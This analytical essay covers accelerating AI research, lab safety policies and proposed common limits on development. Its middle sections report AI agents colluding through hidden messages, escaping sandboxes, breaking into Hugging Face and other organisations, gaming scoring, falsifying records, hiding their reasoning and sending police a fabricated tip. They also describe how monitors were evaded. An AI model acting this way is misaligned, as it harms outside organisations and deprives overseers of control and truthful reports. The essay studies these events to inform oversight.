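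Reasoning models offer a different explanation for some of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves with past data on four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models explain the acceleration since 2024 better than they explain the one METR found, because METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes their arrival, and Anthropic has moved faster since then.

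The strongest reason for doubt is that one year of data is too little to show whether the doubling happened once or is continuing. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within weeks, but the last increase came from adding new internal models to the data. Because these are revised estimates of much the same thing, they don't show that the pace itself rose each time.

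METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. I put the most weight on the finding that Anthropic has become substantially faster, less on the estimate of how much AI contributed, and very little on any forecast that the acceleration will continue.

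### OpenAI's pretraining curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of a different kind in an essay that also proposed common limits on development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concerns how well base models predict the next token in text they have not seen. The score, called *log-perplexity* or cross-entropy loss, is

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

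Lower scores are better, and zero is possible only if the text is completely predictable. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. An OpenAI model that scored about 0.76, equivalent to 47 percent, began to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

The curve is very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. The score then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model did even better.

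Pachocki attributes the steep change in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He also thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years and AI might find them.

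Some of the improvement may be recovery from the pre-training problems that Altman admitted in August. A company that fixes an old weakness can improve quickly for a while without any change in its long-term pace. If OpenAI invested more in pre-training because rivals were ahead there, competition would also have contributed to the improvement.

Pachocki's explanation seems to conflict with METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. The two companies may differ. The measures also differed, since benchmark scores, unlike log-perplexity, include gains from post-training. Pachocki was judging his own company, while METR was an outside assessor but could not publish most of its evidence. Neither account is enough to establish how much automation contributed across the industry.

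The shape of the curve is uncertain too. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own internal code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the score without changing the model's ability. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of older models' general skills. No one knows the lowest possible score. Part of any text is unpredictable, so progress will appear to slow near that floor even if small improvements still bring important new abilities.

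### Does safety work speed up as much?

Agents can do safety research as well. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face a similar problem if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another.

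Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80 points, a method that gets the strong model to 70 with only the weak model's help has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 worth of computing.

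On this problem, the automated alignment researchers clearly outperformed the people. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. Agents do best when they can try many methods and get a reliable score for each. Much safety research lacks such a score, because its purpose is to find dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure. An agent might also raise the score without solving the problem, as models have done in METR's tests.

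Capability research has this difficulty too, but less often. A lab can check within hours whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better, but it may take months to learn whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well when nothing in its input suggests it is being watched.

Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this help will come fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training. He also expects current auditing methods to become less effective, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's safety researchers would then have to replace some of their tools as well as improve them. Pachocki has no published measurements to support his comparison with pre-training, and he has an interest in the limits he proposes. But he was also admitting a weakness in his company's position.

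Release tests follow Amdahl's law, just as research does. Suppose a lab needs 16 weeks to develop a model, including four weeks of tests. If automation makes one week's worth of those tests ten times faster, testing takes about 22 days instead of 28. If the whole cycle meanwhile shrinks to eight weeks, testing's share of it rises from 25 to 39 percent.

Outside assessors have a further disadvantage when a lab keeps its most capable models internal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had finished training at least two more models by the time METR published the review, 16 weeks after 15 July.

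## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: pauses and learning from failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test before public release would not have covered it. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice in the following months, while its rivals kept releasing new models.

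### An attack during a test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It gave agents software to attack in isolated environments and left off some of the safeguards on its public products to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Many agents kept trying anyway. They found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet without permission, and searched other companies' systems for anything that might help them pass.

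METR investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. They had already found a way to cheat, but expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

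The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a run of the same test. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

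### Two pauses and a shelved model

The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its part |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking abilities |
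| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A research model in training gets limited internet access, and the second pause begins |
| 28 September | News reports say that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
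| 1 October | The second pause ends |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its new safety requirements |

The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped using its frontier models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

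OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's safety policy required stronger safeguards in that case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company had confirmed the critical rating but judged the new safeguards good enough for a release, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to selected testers.

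The second pause was broader, covering internal use of the most capable models as well as training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks the public had no confirmation that the pause was over.

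Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had made a separate decision to give up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The requirements of 18 November apply from training to release. OpenAI's staff must build a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese) reports that frontier models no longer have access to the live internet during training and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would slow its releases. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it also said that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

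### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's account of the incidents, it began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. A mistake had given the models access to the open internet.

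Anthropic had also missed some sessions. When it examined them in August, it found a fourth break-in, which dated from January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). The company would probably have taken even longer to discover these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own breach.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described a new program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Separately, it delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay did not depend on any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch.

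The review then expanded from cybersecurity tests to web searches, training and staff use of Claude. On 9 October, Anthropic reported four more kinds of unintended behaviour: running commands on outside servers, submitting real forms, getting around data access limits, and evading restrictions on Claude's web tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. A filter marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

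Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. But it did not tell the police about the false tip of 18 July until October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic decided to cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

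### Did pausing cost OpenAI its position?

Rivals released several models while OpenAI held back its largest run. ARC Prize published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac. During the second pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, according to 9to5Google and Business Today.

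After the first pause, OpenAI still set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, where Astra scored 167 in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes Astra as the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far. Astra came out six days after OpenAI restarted the training run it had delayed, but that run was for later versions of the model, so any harm from the delay would have appeared later.

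The effect of a pause on the index would also have been hard to see. At its recent pace, the index rises by about 0.6 points in two weeks and 0.4 in 11 days. If OpenAI stopped the largest run as soon as it discovered the breach, the run was on hold for 39 days. The index rises by about 1.5 points in that time, which is still within the uncertainty of a model's score. These figures assume that a pause delays everything by its full length, but much of OpenAI's work continued.

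Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have delayed OpenAI longer than either pause. OpenAI released its next flagship on 17 November. If that model replaced Astra, which was planned for October, the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the planned launch date. The decision is unusually clear evidence that a lab in a close race can give up a release because of a test result, although the account of it is based on press reports.

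Claude Fable 5.2's higher score in November does not show that the pauses put Anthropic ahead, because Anthropic had also slowed some of its work and OpenAI was behind on pre-training before the second pause. OpenAI's release plans from before the breach would be better evidence, but the company has not published them.

OpenAI says its new security measures came at "great cost" but has given no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Monitoring is a more lasting expense, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, a lab could run those models only about 83 percent as much (100/120).

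Rivals can also use a company's pause to promote their own safety measures. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks before that statement, and it announced a fourth afterwards.

### What airlines and rocket launches show about failure

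A pause gives a lab time to learn from a failure, but the lab may not use that time well. Two studies of older industries measured learning by whether organisations had fewer failures afterwards.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and less serious incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. After allowing for other influences on safety, they found that airlines generally learned more from past errors with varied causes than from those with similar causes, and had lower accident rates later. When the causes differ, managers can't blame the pilot each time, so they investigate further. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

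In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They estimated how each organisation's past successes and failures separately affected the chance that a later launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from them faded more slowly. The size of a failure also mattered. Managers search for a cause after losing a rocket but have little reason to change anything after a success.

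Organisations can easily mistake a near miss for a success. NASA kept flying its space shuttles after foam from a fuel tank damaged a booster in October 2002. The following January, foam struck the wing of *Columbia*. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. OpenAI's decision on 27 June was similar, because the test was still running and no outside company had reported damage.

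Neither study shows how much an AI lab will learn from its failures. Airlines and launch organisations repeat much the same task, and their crashes and explosions are obvious. A lab may not know for months that a model has broken into another company, and its next model may fail in a new way. An organisation may also have fewer accidents after a bad year only because its luck returns to normal.

### Investigation, changes and recurrence

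OpenAI blamed the breach on training that had rewarded some forms of cheating, tasks that agents could not solve or safely abandon, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blamed missing monitors and its own failure to act on early warnings. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study suggests that looking for more than one cause, as OpenAI did, is useful. But their result concerns variety across many accidents, so it applies only loosely to a single breach.

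The independent investigation was narrower. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI; the visit was initially two days, and the company twice invited them to extend it. They could read the complete records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' reasoning, but relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them and described these tools as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had successfully falsified passages, though only on a small scale.

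METR's agreement with OpenAI also left out the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The training incidents matter most here, because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more frequent during a run that helped produce the model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said the report disclosed any other important removals. A reader commenting on the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for the kind of access that America's transport accident investigators have.

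METR has since proposed that outside investigators trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents for an initial eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information.

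The two labs published far more about these failures than they had to, and Anthropic's discoveries show that such openness can help a rival. But they did not publish everything promptly. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI acknowledged this only after Reuters reported it. Competition gives labs a reason to stay silent, because customers may avoid a lab that admits a failure, while its rivals can learn from the failure without suffering it themselves.

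OpenAI changed its practice and now has rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. When monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false and should otherwise pause the activity. These changes directly address the mistake of 27 June.

Another escape nevertheless occurred on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI had not blocked every escape route, but it had become much faster at responding. This time, the pause began on the day of the incident. In July, agents had unauthorised internet access for 11 days before OpenAI detected the problem, and staff had seen early signs in May.

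During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet through flaws the company had not known about. Some of these flaws had probably been there when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, so it may have resumed too early. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But in October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

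It is too early to tell whether escapes have become rarer. If an escape happens on average once every two months, the hazard is 0.5 a month, and the chance of a quiet period is

P(no escape in t months) = e^(−0.5t)

A lab that had learned nothing would still have a 37 percent chance of going two months without an incident and a 5 percent chance of going six. Incident counts can also mislead, because better monitoring reveals escapes that nobody would have noticed before. Researchers who study airlines compare accidents with the amount of flying. Outsiders would similarly need to know how many risky tests and training runs each lab conducts, and how thoroughly it checks them.

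### When a test before release comes too late

The breach supports Marius Hobbhahn's argument that a model can do damage before its release. He wrote afterwards that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. Public release still matters for misuse, because criminals need access to a model to use it.

Testers could examine a model at intervals during training. If they had done so with OpenAI's research model, they might have seen cheating become more common weeks before July. But a model can change between tests, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. A lab removes safeguards to learn the most a model could do, and some of those safeguards would help stop the model from using its abilities against others.

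This creates another problem for assessors. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that labs had not always tested models or switched on safeguards before using them internally. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the results labs publish before a release may therefore not represent how their own staff have used a model.

Continuous monitoring covers the time between tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved this system using what it learned from the breach. Such monitors work only if models write down what they are really doing.

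That may be changing. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

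These sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and cited the delay in pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work.

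Anthropic's reply is a good argument against treating internal use as a safe alternative to release. A lab that keeps a model to itself protects the public from misuse, but its staff may give the model access to code, internal messages and the internet for months. A rule that requires tests before release never applies if the lab doesn't plan to release the model. Assessors would need access during training and before staff start using the model, so the lab would have to tell them it exists.

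## Safety rules that depend on rivals, and proposals for common limits

A lab's safety policy can cover models that it never releases, because the company decides when the policy applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such policies, and both include provisions that take rivals' actions into account. A lab that promises to wait regardless of its competitors may fall behind them, but one that waits only if they do may never wait. In 2026 people inside the labs proposed several solutions to this problem, all of which require the labs to slow down together.

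### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. A group of senior safety staff reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

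The framework has an exception for competition. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

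A developer can reasonably argue for weakening its safeguards when a rival releases a model without any. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 people who try to use its model for an attack. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, those 90 people can use that one instead. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent few attacks but still annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. The argument only works if the two models are equally capable. If OpenAI's model is better, weakening its safeguards gives attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

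OpenAI's condition that it remain stricter than the other developer also limits how far standards can fall. If two labs followed the same rule, neither could undercut the other. But a third lab without such a rule could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own, so standards would depend most on the least careful developer at the frontier.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promised a public announcement only if it formally changes its requirements, so outsiders may never learn how much a rival's release influenced a particular decision.

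OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI has built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which need no major new training run. Longer studies, such as laboratory trials, take place if the safety group asks for them. OpenAI thus fits its testing to the pace of its releases. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

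### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a stronger promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The original promise made no exception for ordinary competition. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, added one in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures.

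Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding for the most dangerous capabilities. For example, they call for a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

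Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on its rivals. Its promises mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. For AI research, a model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The last row of the table follows from the other rows but is not in the policy itself.

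| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals that have or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
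| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close behind and cannot show that the risk is contained | No promise to delay |

A lab is under the most pressure to hurry in the last situation. That situation is also likely, given that the first rival model to match GPT-5 came out only 103 days later. Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead in weeks or months, so its own managers would decide whether the first row applied.

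Anthropic still has obligations in the last situation. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the report relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models create similar risks anyway, it must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and governments. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must approve it. These rules make a decision to continue more visible and slightly harder, but they do not give testers any extra time.

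### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

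The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is open to doubt. In Li Gan's model, restraint by one lab lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. But the model omits the benefit that Anthropic fears losing, because its labs do not learn from one another's safety research. The effect of a lone pause therefore depends on how much of a lab's safety research its rivals use, and on whether the lab could do that research with models a few months behind the frontier.

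Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new policy that have less to do with competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on evidence like this. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

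The laboratory trial illustrates how a fast pace can weaken a pledge without anyone breaking it. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger depends on someone establishing that a model has reached it. If this takes longer than building the next model, the evidence will always be about an earlier model.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much, since any company could rewrite its own policy when it became burdensome. Anthropic had issued four more versions of its policy by 8 July, and the latest still had an appendix on competitors.

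In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that the change was part of a wider pattern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that, according to the institute's seven outside reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

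The grades are less reliable than the finding about pledges. Several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and four of the companies, including the three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, a French developer, complained that the method penalises open-weight models because their users add their own safeguards. Readers can check the finding about pledges by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy, and Anthropic's new version no longer contains the pledge.

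### The race to the top

Anthropic worries about AI but has long argued that it should build it anyway, because other companies will build frontier models regardless and it is better if at least one of the leading labs cares a great deal about safety. That lab can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models. It can also show that a safeguard works in a product with millions of users and that customers still buy the product, which makes it hard for rivals to call the safeguard impractical. Rivals then come under pressure from their own staff, customers and governments to adopt it too, and legislators can eventually require what several companies already do. Anthropic calls this process a *race to the top*. It argues that a lab that sold weaker models, or only published advice, would have much less influence at every step.

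OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such policies. Anthropic counts all of this as a success, though it was judging its own strategy. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some would probably have published them without Anthropic's example.

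The safety measures that spread were relatively easy to adopt. A company can write a policy or run a filter without falling behind its rivals, and Anthropic described the cost of its biological safeguards as reasonable. Keeping the promise to pause would have delayed a lab's work, and the leading labs later weakened that promise. Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, weakened its promise by adding an exception for careless rivals six months before OpenAI did.

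The argument therefore supports staying at the frontier to promote safeguards that take little time. It gives much less reason to expect that competing labs will copy longer tests or slower development. Its supporters also have to consider that a careful lab at the frontier is one more competitor for the others to worry about. If that lab has to give up its strictest rules to stay there, it sets less of an example. A supporter could reply that influence over laws will matter more than any company's pledge. That is possible, but the case for staying in the race then depends on whether the leading labs actually obtain a common rule.

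### From the employees' letter to Pachocki's limits

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The following month, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that competition made it impossible for any lab to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

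Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had written on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

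On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

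Pachocki made the most specific proposal on 22 November, in the essay that published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores. He suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He wants to start with one limit and add others later, and he also called for shared standards for testing models before their first use, according to The Free Press Journal. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Altman supported the idea. But no other developer had publicly agreed to it when the first reports appeared, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

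| Proposal (2026) | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to a lab that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The pace of development worldwide | An international body or system that does not exist yet | Governments would have to decide |
| Amodei's essay, September | The rate of progress without adequate checks | Outside evaluators inside the labs | No agreed penalty, but evaluators might expose it |
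| White House accord, September | No limit on pace | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Pachocki's limits, November | Log-perplexity and other measures, until monitoring improves | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

Under Pachocki's rule, faster safety research brings the next model forward, so a lab in a hurry has a reason to fund that research. A fixed waiting period of, say, three months gives it no such reason, because the lab can continue at the end whether or not it has learned anything. But Pachocki's rule would also give labs a reason to declare the milestone reached, so someone other than the labs would have to judge whether it had been. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, which is a good argument for stopping before that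 range.

Whether the missing penalties matter depends on what the labs want. Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a lab that slows down alone gets nothing. If a lab that races alone gets 4, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is what Axios calls the labs' situation. An agreement then needs a penalty to survive. If a lab that races alone gets only 2, because the danger also threatens the lab that creates it, each lab prefers to slow down as long as the other does. The labs then mainly need to see what their rivals are doing.

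Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's results on secret development suggest that Amodei's evaluators would help a lot in the second situation. In the first, they would only reveal that the agreement had failed. Their value also depends on what they are allowed to publish. A rival deciding whether to keep waiting would need more than the heavily redacted report METR published on Anthropic.

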